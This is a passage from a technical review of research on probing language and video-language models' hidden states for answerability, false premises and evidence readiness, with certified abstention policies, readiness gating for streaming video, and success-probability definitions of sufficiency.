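The near-perfect scores for answerability also need a correction, because much of what the probes detected was available without a language model. A classifier that used only the words of each SelfAware question, ignoring their order, reached an AUROC of 0.87.

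Kamiński and colleagues' word-frequency classifier did even better on SelfAware, and they found the same weakness in KUQ, another collection of questions with no known answer. A classifier of this kind trained on either collection scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. KUQ's two classes also come from different sources, so good results on both collections are not independent confirmation.

However, Kamiński and colleagues found that hidden states separated even the SelfAware questions that the word-frequency classifier got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The probes therefore detect something beyond vocabulary, but Wagner's figures of 0.97 to 0.99 do not measure how much.

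### Asking the model

Wagner also tested whether asking a model would reveal the problem, using P(IK) before the answer and P(True) after it. The table shows how well each score separated answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Score | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| P(IK) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
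| P(True) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Asking Gemma or Llama directly recovers much of the signal. In the Qwen models, asking adds little to answer-confidence. The smallest model gives the best P(IK) and the largest gives the worst, so size does not explain the differences. Wagner therefore limits the claim about SelfAware to answer-confidence, rather than applying it to all of a model's output.

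Experiments with passages support that limit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, cite Wagner for the point that answerability and correctness can support different decisions about abstaining. They gave two models a fixed sentence to use when a passage lacked the answer, and measured the probability each model assigned to that sentence. They judged forecasts of answerability by Brier loss, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true label. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On SQuAD, the output probability scored 0.097 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.119 for Gemma 2 9B, while probes scored 0.088 and 0.099. A model's output probabilities can therefore contain substantial information about answerability. The output measure that fails on SelfAware is the probability of the words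 in the model's answer.

### Unanswerable for anyone, or unknown to this model

SelfAware tests what this report calls answerability, and its labels are the same for every model. Seo and colleagues point out that "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable regardless of how much a model knows about mountains. They argue that sorting such questions requires reading comprehension but not self-knowledge.

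Many wrong answers to factual questions probably come from missing knowledge, which means the model did not have enough to answer in the model-relative sense of sufficiency. The probe still scores these questions like the ones the model answered correctly. It therefore tracks whether a question has an answer, and would be a poor guide to whether the model knows that answer.

Wagner tested something closer to the model's own knowledge in a smaller experiment on capitals, official languages and currencies. The items came in groups of three with the same form. In a group about capitals, one item paired a country with its true capital, one paired the same country with a wrong capital, and one concerned a country the model was unlikely to know well, such as Nauru or Comoros. For Gemma, Wagner built a score from 16 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states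 down into many features, few of which are active at once. For the smallest Qwen model, Wagner used an ordinary probe.

These internal scores identified the unfamiliar countries better than uncertainty in the output did. On capitals (59 groups), the internal scores had an AUROC of 0.98 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, compared with 0.55 and 0.52 for output uncertainty. On languages (28 groups), they had an AUROC of 0.93 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen, compared with 0.42 and 0.45. Because the items had the same form, style cannot explain these results as easily as it can explain those on SelfAware.

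Fame might explain them, however, because Wagner chose the unfamiliar countries by prominence, using fixed lists and counts of linked Wikipedia pages, before running the models. A score that tracked fame would do well even if the model could give the capital of Nauru. Wagner checked this on 30 groups of countries matched for population. The measure of prominence was no better than chance there, but the internal score still reached 0.96, which makes fame a less likely explanation. The "unknown" label is still a guess about whether the model can give the right capital, because it is based on prominence and not on the model's answers.

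### False premises in real questions

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) is a harder test of answerability because its answerable and unanswerable questions come from the same source. It contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. For instance, one person asked how power plants store current, which they do not do. The false premise is often only implied. Another person asked how martial artists punch through cement blocks without breaking a hand, which wrongly assumes that the blocks are strong.

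Yu and colleagues labeled each question using its most upvoted reply. Two annotators judged whether the reply pointed out a false premise, and a third settled disagreements. A question could therefore be labeled sound because the reply missed its false premise. The labels also depend partly on what counts as a false premise. Yu and colleagues note that another team found false premises in only 10% of questions from the same forum, because that team excluded cases where the reply rejected a premise only in part.

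Wagner sampled 500 questions with false premises and 500 without for each model. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.77 on these questions. A classifier given only the words reached 0.59, so wording accounts for much less of the result than on SelfAware. Classifiers trained on answer-confidence reached 0.50 to 0.54. Wagner also asked the models for P(IK) and P(True), and asked them directly whether the question rested on a false premise. The best of these methods reached 0.67.

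The figures support a weaker claim than Wagner's conclusion that the models represent a problem they will not report. Llama's direct answers about the premise reached 0.65, well above chance and not far below the weakest probe. The model therefore reports some of the problem, and its hidden states contain somewhat more. The probes also learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the direct questions included none.

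CREPE has no class of wrong answers either, because the replies are long explanations that Wagner could not grade by matching them to accepted forms. The result shows that hidden states contain information about false premises that answer-confidence lacks, but it cannot show whether this information is separate from correctness. The three-class evidence comes only from SelfAware, where style is the main weakness.

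Larger models also fail to challenge false premises, although less often. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested models on flawed requests to a recommendation system. Without prompting, Llama 3.1 8B pointed out the flaw 19% of the time, the 70-billion-parameter version 23%, and GPT-5.5 60%. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning first, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they failed to challenge 26 to 42% of false claims built into questions. Both experiments measured only what the models wrote, so they do not show whether the hidden states of larger models contain a signal that the replies lack.

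### Using the probe to decide when to check a premise

Wagner next tested whether the CREPE probe could improve a model's replies. Before running the test, Wagner set the hypotheses and the conditions for abandoning them. The test used 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, none of them used to train the probe. One prompt only asked for an answer, while the other also told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

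With the plain prompt, Llama challenged none of the false premises, though the count included only explicit denials that matched a list of phrases and may have missed gentler corrections. Telling Llama to check premises made it object more often, but not much better at choosing when to object. It challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic.

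In the gated version, Wagner used the probe to choose each question's prompt. The 35% of questions with the lowest answerability scores got the instruction to check premises, and the rest got the plain prompt. For comparison, a random gate sent the same share of questions to the checking prompt.

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises challenged | Llama 3.1 8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: sound questions challenged |
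|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always check | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random gate | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Probe gate | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe gate beats the random gate on both counts, so the probe supplies useful information and does not merely reduce the number of challenges. Precision usually means the share of challenges that hit a false premise. By that definition, Llama's precision rises from 74/(74 + 57), or 56%, when the model always checks to 42/(42 + 14), or 75%, with the probe gate. Wagner describes the gain as roughly a tripling of precision, which these figures do not support. The figure of three matches the ratio of false to sound premises that Llama challenges with the gate.

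Precision would be lower in ordinary use, where most premises are sound. If 25 of every 100 questions had a false premise, as on the Reddit forum, then at the measured rates the gated model would challenge about 10 of those 25 and miss about 15. It would also challenge about 10 of the 75 sound questions, so half of its challenges would be mistaken. Always checking would be less precise, with about 18 justified challenges and 43 mistaken ones.

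A justified challenge can still contain a bad correction. Wagner used an automatic check to compare Llama's challenges with CREPE's reference corrections, and the check confirmed 53% of the explicit challenges. If the same share held for the gated version, about 22% of the false premises would receive a confirmed correction. The share that would receive a good correction may be higher, because the check can miss one that is worded differently from the reference.

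None of Wagner's four policies chose the prompt by first asking the model whether the premise was false, a question that Llama answered with an AUROC of 0.65. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement requires access to hidden states. Poor checking also does harm outside this experiment. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that weak checking of presuppositions makes a model worse at general question answering.

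### Two thresholds and two risk budgets

Wagner's other use of the signals returns to SelfAware and to abstention. A policy decides whether to give the user the model's answer or withhold it. Wagner describes each policy by three rates:

- R_U is the share of unanswerable questions to which the policy gives an answer.
- R_W is the share of the model's wrong answers to answerable questions that the policy lets through.
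- Coverage is the share of the model's right answers that the policy lets through.

The aim is high coverage while R_U and R_W each stay within a budget. Wagner set the budgets at 0.15 for R_U and 0.50 for R_W. The R_W budget is lenient, since it allows up to half of the wrong answers through.

The two-threshold policy, which Wagner calls factorized abstention, gives an answer only if

s_A ≥ τ_A and s_C ≥ τ_C,

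where s_A is the answerability score, s_C is answer-confidence, and τ_A and τ_C are thresholds. The reason for using both follows from the L shape. Wrong answers and unanswerable questions have similar confidence, so a confidence threshold strict enough to exclude the unanswerable questions also excludes many right answers. Right and wrong answers have similar answerability scores, so a threshold on answerability does little to remove the wrong ones.

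To certify a policy, Wagner divided the questions into three parts. He used the first to train the probe and choose thresholds, which then stayed fixed. On the second, he counted the unanswerable questions and wrong answers that got through. From each count, he computed a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true rate at which a count that low would still occur 5% of the time. A policy was certified if both bounds fell within their budgets. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Wagner used the third part to measure coverage.

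With Llama, none of the 41 unanswerable questions got through. If the true rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)⁴¹, which equals 0.05 when r = 0.07. That upper bound is well within the budget of 0.15. Of the 18 wrong answers, 3 got through, a rate of 0.17, but with so few cases the upper bound is 0.38.

Wagner compared the two-threshold policy with policies that use only one of the scores and with a learned fusion, which combines the scores into one number and applies one threshold. The table gives coverage as the number of right answers in the test set. A tick marks a certified policy.

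| Policy | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence only | 1 of 8 ✓ | 3 of 8 | 3 of 11 ✓ | 5 of 16 ✓ | 7 of 17 |
| Answerability only | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 11 ✓ | 7 of 16 ✓ | 6 of 17 ✓ |
| Learned fusion | 7 of 8 ✓ | 6 of 8 | 8 of 11 | 13 of 16 ✓ | 8 of 17 |
| Two thresholds | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 11 | 12 of 16 ✓ | 8 of 17 ✓ |

For Llama, the two-threshold policy had a coverage of 0.75, compared with 0.31 for answer-confidence alone and 0.81 for the learned fusion. Using both signals was clearly better than using confidence alone in this test, but the difference between the two-threshold policy and the fusion was a single question. Across the five models, the two-threshold policy was certified only twice, while each single-score policy was certified three times. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the two-threshold policy let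 through every right answer but also 9 of 22 wrong ones in the certification part, which put the upper bound at 0.60.

These results don't fully support two of Wagner's claims for the two-threshold policy. Wagner writes that it was the only policy certified for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, but the threshold on answerability alone was also certified, with lower coverage. Wagner also argues that fusion cannot give separate guarantees for the two kinds of error, but Llama's fusion policy passed the same two tests, with the same bounds of 0.07 and 0.38. The two-threshold policy does have the advantage that an overseer can tighten one threshold without changing the other.

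Each test part has 8 to 17 right answers, so the coverage figures depend heavily on which questions fall there. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random divisions of the data for each of the four smaller models. The two-threshold policy was certified in 68 of the 100 runs for Llama and in 18 to 32 for the others. Llama's coverage averaged 0.59, compared with 0.75 in the main comparison. In the certified runs, R_U never exceeded its budget on the test questions, and R_W did so in at most 1 run of 18 for any model.

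Even a certified policy lets through many wrong answers when the model is weak. Of 100 answerable questions, Llama gets about 42 right and 58 wrong. At the coverage and error rate in the main comparison, the user would receive about 32 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the certificate allows up to 22 wrong ones. When Wagner tried tighter wrong-answer budgets of 0.20 and 0.30, the two-threshold policy failed certification for every model. Each certification part held only 18 to 23 wrong answers, so a strict budget would be hard to certify even with better signals.

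Wagner did not compare these policies with an instruction to abstain. Kamiński and colleagues made that comparison for single questions, using a gate based on their own probes. The gate improved on the models' ordinary behaviour but did worse than a one-line prompt instructing them to abstain.

Certification reduces coverage far more on CREPE because the probe is weaker there. Wagner set one budget, allowing answers to at most 15% of questions with false premises, and four of the five models met it. In the test part, the four certified policies answered only 9 to 25% of the sound questions.

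## Video models that register whether the evidence has arrived

Wagner's answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, so a probe could partly separate them by style. Video avoids this problem because the evidence for the same question can be missing at one moment and present a few seconds later. In October 2026, Ben-Ami and colleagues used this to look for a signal of evidence readiness in open video-language models, which take sampled video frames along with text. Their labels come from annotators' timestamps in existing video datasets, so the labels do not depend on the model's answers.

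Models that watch live video have to decide when to respond, and they often respond too early. *PACE* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 92.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's mistaken decisions to respond came before the relevant event had finished.

### Windows, prefixes and the clock

The main format is a 16-second window of 32 frames that moves forward two seconds at a time. A window counts as ready if it covers all the marked evidence and as not ready if it covers none. The researchers left out partly covered cases when they trained and scored the probes. A question can go from ready back to not ready when its evidence leaves the window, because the label depends only on the frames currently in the window.

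The second format is a growing prefix, which runs from the start of the video to the current moment. A question counts as ready once one frame of the prefix falls inside a marked segment. Applying the stricter rule to two of the prefix datasets changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.011.

Elapsed time can help predict either label. A longer prefix is more likely to contain the evidence, and a score based on time alone reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 on the three main prefix datasets. Fixed windows all have the same length, but time still predicts readiness if every unready window comes from before the evidence, because late windows are then always ready. On clips from Oops!, a collection of videos in which something goes wrong, time alone reached 0.950 under this sampling. Drawing unready windows from both before and after the evidence cut that to 0.527. The AUROC of the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B,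 the main model in the experiment, fell only from 0.919 to 0.874, so the probe was not relying mainly on elapsed time.

Ben-Ami and colleagues ran seven models on the same Oops! windows, with unready windows from both sides. They trained the probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and tested them on videos not used in training. For comparison, the table includes a probe on the image features at the language model's input.

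| Model | Readiness probe (AUROC) | Image features only (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.874 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.905 | 0.632 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.826 | 0.645 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.761 | 0.615 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.770 | 0.627 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.733 | 0.579 |

The signal was strongest between 50% and 80% of the way through each model. The probability that a model gave to its own answer separated the same windows with scores of only 0.514 to 0.651. The first four models in the table are built on Qwen3 language models, so they are not fully independent. All seven are much smaller than frontier models.

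Every Oops! item uses the question "What happens in this video?", and only the answer options differ. A probe could therefore score well here by detecting that something had gone wrong, regardless of the question. Ruling that out requires a test in which the label depends on the question.

### Two questions and two clips

Suppose a baby smiles early in a video and a dog runs away near the end. One question is why the baby smiles, and the other is where the dog goes. The researchers cut two windows from such a video, each containing the evidence for only one question.

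| | Question about the baby | Question about the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Early window | ready | not ready |
| Late window | not ready | ready |

Each window appears once as ready and once as not ready. Any score based only on the frames, such as brightness, motion or elapsed time, therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A score based only on the question also has an AUROC of 0.5, because each question appears once under each label. A probe can beat chance only by using the match between the question and the frames.

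Ben-Ami and colleagues built 1,208 of these sets from NExT-GQA, a dataset of everyday videos, and the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.727. Changing the question on identical frames reversed the readout in the expected direction in 66.1% of pairs, against 50% by chance. They also computed a difference-in-differences for each set,

DiD = [s(W₁, q₁) − s(W₁, q₂)] − [s(W₂, q₁) − s(W₂, q₂)],

where s is the probe's estimated probability of readiness and window Wᵢ contains the evidence for question qᵢ. Any constant preference for one question or one window cancels out. The average was 0.43, and the value was positive in 945 of the 1,196 sets that passed a check for black or blank frames.

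The result is clear on average but noisy for any one question, since about a third of the swaps went the wrong way. A second model, InternVL3.5-8B, did about as well, getting 65.4% of the swaps right, but not on the same pairs. The sizes of its shifts correlated only weakly with Qwen's, at about 0.2.

Imprecise labels probably account for some of the errors. Qwen answered 77.9% of questions correctly when the marked evidence was in the window and 63.9% when it was not, so a good inference or guess was possible from many "unready" windows. The researchers knew exactly whether the evidence was present when they pasted recoloured objects into kitchen videos and asked about their colour. In that test, changing the question reversed the readout in 98.1% of 520 pairs.

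The crossed design doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the probe registers whether the things mentioned in the question are on screen. A clip can show the right person without making clear what that person did, so the model could still lack enough to answer. One relevant test used questions whose evidence was spread over several segments. The probe's score averaged 0.15 when the model had seen none of the segments, 0.43 when it had seen half and 0.69 when it had seen all of them. The score seems to rise gradually as relevant material appears rather than jump when the last piece arrives, although averaging over many questions could hide sudden jumps in individual ones.

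Human judgements give better support for reading the signal as sufficiency. Two people judged whether each of 900 sets of frames, exactly as the model had received them, was enough to answer the question. They agreed on 83% of the sets, and a third person settled the rest. The human verdicts differed from the timestamp labels in 24 to 30% of cases. Although the probe had learned from timestamps, it agreed better with the people, with an AUROC on three datasets of 0.871 to 0.944 against their verdicts and 0.671 to 0.791 against the timestamps. The likely reason is that errors in individual timestamps partly cancel out over thousands of training examples. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.643 to 0.691 against the human verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash, shown the same frames and asked directly whether they were enough, reached 0.576 to 0.629.

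### Wrong answers with the evidence in view

To separate readiness from correctness, the researchers took 2,400 actions from HD-EPIC, a set of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view. For each action they cut one window that contained it and one that did not, and asked which of five actions the person performs. They kept the questions the model got wrong, so the data include 681 cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B had the evidence but answered wrongly. The table shows the average readiness score in each of the four classes, with the number of cases in brackets.

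| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence absent | 0.27 (1,553) | 0.41 (847) |
| Evidence present | 0.58 (681) | 0.74 (1,719) |

In each column, the average score is more than 0.3 higher when the evidence is present. A signal that tracked only correctness would give both cells in a column the same score. The probe separated present from absent evidence with an AUROC of 0.722 among wrong answers and 0.753 among right ones. This is stronger evidence of separate signals than Wagner's experiment on SelfAware, because the ready and unready cases here share the same question and answer options.

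The score also depends on correctness. In each row of the table, right answers score about 0.15 higher than wrong ones, which is half the effect of the evidence. Correctness seems to play a larger role when measured by AUROC, where the score tracks it about as well as it tracks readiness. Ben-Ami and colleagues report that the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.737 when the evidence was present and 0.726 when it was absent.

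Some of this overlap would appear even if the probe responded only to evidence. A window without the action may still show the cook reaching for a knife, which gives the model part of the evidence and makes a right answer more likely. When a window does include the action, the model may perceive it clearly in some cases and poorly in others. Both effects would make the score resemble model-relative sufficiency, the chance that this model answers correctly from what it has. The experiment shows that the probe responds to more than correctness, but it doesn't rule out that correctness also affects the score.

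### Confidence and other measures of uncertainty

The model's confidence in its answer explains little of the readiness score. When the researchers sorted the kitchen windows into six groups by confidence, the probe still separated ready from unready windows within each group, with AUROCs of 0.688 to 0.757. When they removed the part of the score that a linear function of confidence could predict, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0002 on any dataset.

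Stated confidence also seems to change little when video frames are missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 when the researchers cut its input from 18 frames to 6.

Ben-Ami and colleagues then compared the probe with eleven uncertainty estimators in a practical task. The model produces an answer for each window of a video as it plays, and at the deadline a rule returns the answer from the window with the highest score. The estimators included how often sampled answers agreed, how much they differed in meaning, how stable the answer was when the options were reordered, and the probability of "yes" when the researchers asked the model whether it had enough evidence. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the rules.

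| Rule for choosing the window | Oops! | ActivityNet-Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Last window | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Asking whether the evidence is enough | 59.0% | 40.8% |
| Average confidence over reordered options | 59.6% | 56.5% |
| Answer-confidence | 60.6% | 54.0% |
| Trained combination of the other scores | 63.1% | 56.5% |
| Readiness probe | 67.6% | 64.7% |

The probe beat all eleven estimators on both datasets, and adding the other scores to it made no detectable difference. Confidence and agreement among answers were better at predicting whether the model was right than whether the evidence was present, so they often picked the wrong window. The comparison favours the probe, however, because it covers the two natural-video settings where choosing by readiness helped most, and because the probe learned from labelled windows in each dataset while the estimators had no such training.

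Asking the model directly worked fairly well on Oops! and poorly on ActivityNet-Captions. The streaming system in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) also uses a yes-or-no question about whether the frames are enough, but it measures how far the log-odds of "yes" have moved since the first check. This corrects for a general tendency to answer yes. The correction would not have changed the results in the table, because subtracting the same amount from all of a question's windows doesn't change which one scores highest.

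### An option the models rarely choose

On NExT-GQA, the researchers added the option "Not enough evidence yet" to each question. Qwen3-VL-8B chose it in 9.7% of unready cases and 3.8% of ready ones. InternVL3.5-8B chose it in 7.5% and 2.1%, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B in 0.3% and 0.0%. Readiness probes for InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B both had an AUROC of 0.720 on identical inputs, so probe performance does not explain why InternVL3.5-8B deferred much more often.

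These low rates do not show that the models were hiding or ignoring a lack of evidence. In the crossed NExT-GQA windows, Qwen was right 63.9% of the time without the marked evidence, so deferring would often have meant giving up a right answer. Models deferred much more when guessing was harder. In the test with recoloured objects, where an object's usual colour was no guide, two models deferred in 59.2% and 52.5% of unready cases and in less than 1% of ready ones. Text models can also have low abstention rates. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information.

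### Steering from deferring to answering

To test whether the models use the signal, Ben-Ami and colleagues steered two of them. They took pairs of windows from kitchen videos, one with the evidence and one without, and found 32 directions that captured most of the variation in how the hidden states differed within pairs. They then ran the model on a window without the evidence and moved its hidden state along those directions towards the state from the matching window with the evidence. They did this at a middle layer, before a probe could reliably read the model's chosen letter, so that the edit would not simply insert an answer.

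In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit switched the reply from "not enough evidence" to one of the substantive answers in 101 cases. A control edit of the same size, aimed at the state from a different pair, did so in 3 cases. The effect grew with the strength of the edit and was larger than that of 35 alternative directions. In InternVL3.5-8B, using the same layer and method, the edit switched 91 replies and the control switched 7.

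This is better causal evidence than the steering by Lavi and colleagues, because the directions here came from differences in evidence, whereas Lavi and colleagues chose theirs for its effect on the word "unanswerable". However, these directions are not the probe's direction, and they need not include the shift that all pairs share, because the researchers subtracted the average difference between the pairs before finding the 32 directions. The control moved the state towards another question's evidence and had almost no effect, so the successful edit may have carried information about the particular action. The overall mix of answers stayed within a margin set in advance, which counts against that possibility.

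The experiment shows that adding this component is sufficient to make the models answer, but not that it is necessary. If it were necessary, subtracting it should have made the models defer, and more so than other edits of the same size. But subtracting it changed the output no more than the matched control did. The strictest attempt to disable one component even strengthened the effect of adding the signal. The models may have other routes from the evidence to the decision to answer.

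### Readiness Gating

The researchers use the probe to time answers, a method they call *Readiness Gating*. One version waits until a deadline and returns the answer from the highest-scoring window, as in the comparison with the estimators. The other converts the readiness score and the model's confidence to ranks, based on the training data, and stops watching at the first window where both ranks clear a threshold.

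This was more accurate than stopping on confidence alone after the same average amount of video, by 9.75 percentage points on a task about film trailers, 6.03 on Oops! and 4.66 on ActivityNet-Captions. The trailer task suits the method because only one window in eight contains the evidence. The probe takes about a microsecond to run, while processing a window takes a quarter of a second.

The version with a deadline beat confidence in 24 of 26 set-ups, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 15. The median gain was 3.85 points on fixed windows and 3.26 on growing prefixes. Gating helps less when the wrong options are easier to rule out, because a model that can already answer from whatever is on screen gains little from waiting for the right moment. When the researchers kept the ActivityNet-Captions videos but replaced the wrong options with easier ones, accuracy from answering at the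 end rose from 35.8% to 79.5%, and the gain from gated stopping fell from 4.66 points to 1.10.

All these figures come from replaying recorded results. In a live test with 64 questions, the number of correct answers differed from the replay by two, but the policy chose the same window for only 44% of the questions. Many windows have nearly equal scores, so tiny numerical differences change which one the policy chooses. The method can therefore improve accuracy without reliably identifying when the evidence arrived.

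Some streaming systems already include a trained trigger that decides when to respond. In MMDuet, this trigger is a linear function of the hidden state, like the probe. On 1,204 Oops! windows, MMDuet's relevance trigger separated ready from unready windows with an AUROC of 0.607, while a probe trained on the same hidden states reached 0.843. The absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.016, but a cosine near zero is weak evidence, so the gap between the AUROCs matters more. That gap shows that MMDuet's hidden states contain readiness information that its trigger mostly does not capture. MMDuet's developers trained the trigger for a different task, and it performed well on that task in the researchers' check, so the gap does not make MMDuet a worse system.

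### New footage needs a new threshold

Probes trained on some datasets also worked on others. When the researchers held out an entire family of datasets from training, the probe's AUROC on that family was 0.653 to 0.761, on average 92% of the AUROC of a probe trained on it.

The probe's threshold did not transfer to OVO-Bench, a separate benchmark for streaming video. A probe trained elsewhere ranked windows with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for one trained on OVO-Bench itself. But with its original threshold, it classified 99.3% of the windows as ready when only 13% were, and its accuracy was 13.8%. Resetting the threshold with eight labelled videos raised accuracy to 86.5%.

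The new threshold is less impressive than it looks, because calling every window "not ready" would be right 86.9% of the time. It stops the probe from approving nearly everything, but does not make the probe a useful yes-or-no detector. The probe is still useful for ranking windows, since picking the best of several needs no threshold. An overseer deciding whether a single answer had enough evidence behind it cannot use the ranking that way. Lavi and colleagues' direction for unanswerable questions had the same weakness when they moved it between reading tasks.

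### From video to text

In the closest counterpart in text, *Knowing When to Stop*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) revealed documents to language models 10% at a time. They labelled a prefix sufficient once it included the last piece of information needed for the answer, and trained probes on the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The probes detected sufficient prefixes with F1 scores of 88, 90, 87 and 91 for models of 1, 8, 14 and 70 billion parameters. Asking the same models whether they had enough information gave scores of 53, 70, 78 and 83.

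Text revealed in steps has the same clock problem as video. Xie and colleagues spread the answers evenly through the documents, which prevents a bias towards early or late answers, but longer prefixes are still more likely to be sufficient. If the answer is equally likely to fall in any of the ten steps, a rule can ignore the text and call every prefix sufficient from the fourth step onwards. On average, 4.9 of the 7 prefixes it accepts are sufficient, out of 5.5 sufficient prefixes in total, which gives it an F1 of 78. The probes score 9 to 13 points higher, so they probably do detect something in the text, but this margin is much smaller than their scores alone suggest. Of the models that were simply asked, only the largest clearly beat the rule. Larger models did better when asked, which suggests that probes may have less of an advantage over asking in frontier models.

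*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) applies the question swap to text, keeping a piece of evidence word for word and changing the causal question it is meant to address. For example, similar earlier trends in sixth-grade mathematics scores support a comparison of sixth-grade results between two groups of schools, but not of ninth-grade results. Linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters classified both members of a pair correctly in 18 to 21 of 49 pairs. In the one model where the researchers tested this, probes given only the evidence, or only the question and its background, got no complete pair right. Hidden states in text models therefore also reflect how evidence bears on a particular question. However, the test mainly concerns relevance, and relevant evidence may still not be enough to answer the question.

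The largest obstacle to applying the video result to text is that a model may answer from memory. It has no memory of what a particular cook picked up in a kitchen video, so without the evidence it can only infer or guess. But it may be able to answer a question about a well-known fact before the supporting document arrives. Evidence readiness would then be low while the model's chance of answering correctly was high, so a probe trained on one could be misleading about the other.

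## When sufficiency is measured by the model's own success

The video experiments label evidence by timestamps, so a question can count as ready even when the model gets it wrong. A sceptic could object that people ask whether a model has enough to answer because they want to know whether to trust the answer. On this view, a model has enough exactly when it will probably be right, whatever the timestamps show. Sufficiency is then the same thing as expected correctness, and there are no two separate signals to find.

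### Right answers from insufficient documents

Sufficiency labels assigned without considering the model often don't match what the model can do. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Joren and colleagues found that three leading models of 2024 each answered at least 35% of the questions correctly when the documents were insufficient.

The researchers sorted such successes into eight types, including the lucky guesses and remembered answers already mentioned. In three other types, the answer depends on a chain of facts, and the model infers a missing link, remembers it, or follows an unusually long series of cross-references. In another, the model correctly guesses what an ambiguous question means. The last type consists of labelling or grading errors.

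Joren and colleagues think prior knowledge explains most of the models' successes when the documents do not settle the question, because the models also answer many of these questions without documents. But some successes remained after the researchers removed those questions, so such documents can still help a model answer.

The causes only partly support the sceptic. A model that remembers the missing fact arguably does have enough to answer. But a success rate also gives credit to a model that guesses whether there will be an eclipse this year and is right half the time without any basis for its answer.

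Joren and colleagues also tested whether their labels help predict errors. They fitted a simple model to the sufficiency label and the answering model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, then let the system withhold its least reliable answers. Compared with using the self-estimate alone, this raised accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10% for Gemma 27B when it answered only its safest questions, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the label added nothing. The gains show that the self-estimates lacked some of the information in the label, but because a different model supplied the labels, they are not evidence that the answering models contain a separate sufficiency signal.

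### A success rate as the definition

Li and colleagues accept the sceptic's definition. They argue that the choice between answering and gathering more information depends on how likely an answer is to be correct, so that likelihood is what sufficiency should mean. In full, their success probability for an evidence state x is

p\*(x) = Pr[g(ŷ, y\*) = 1], with ŷ drawn from π₀(· | x).

Here π₀ is a fixed model, ŷ is an answer sampled from it, y\* is the reference answer, and g is a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

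Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model in three stages to predict this number. First, the researchers build several evidence states for each problem by showing different parts of its evidence. A medical case might appear with the patient's history alone, then with an X-ray added, then with a biopsy as well. For MuSiQue questions, which need three paragraphs, they replace the missing paragraphs with irrelevant ones so that the amount of text does not reveal how much evidence is missing.

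In the second stage, the fixed model answers ten times from each state. The fraction of correct answers, p̂(x), estimates p\*(x).

In the third, a copy of the model learns to predict that fraction before answering. Its prompt asks whether the information is sufficient for it to answer correctly, and offers two replies, A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". The confidence c is the probability of A when only these two replies count. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce

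L = −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c).

This loss, averaged over repeated sampling, is lowest when c equals p\*(x), even though ten answers give only a rough estimate of p\*(x). The prompt is about sufficiency, but the label is the average correctness of the ten answers.

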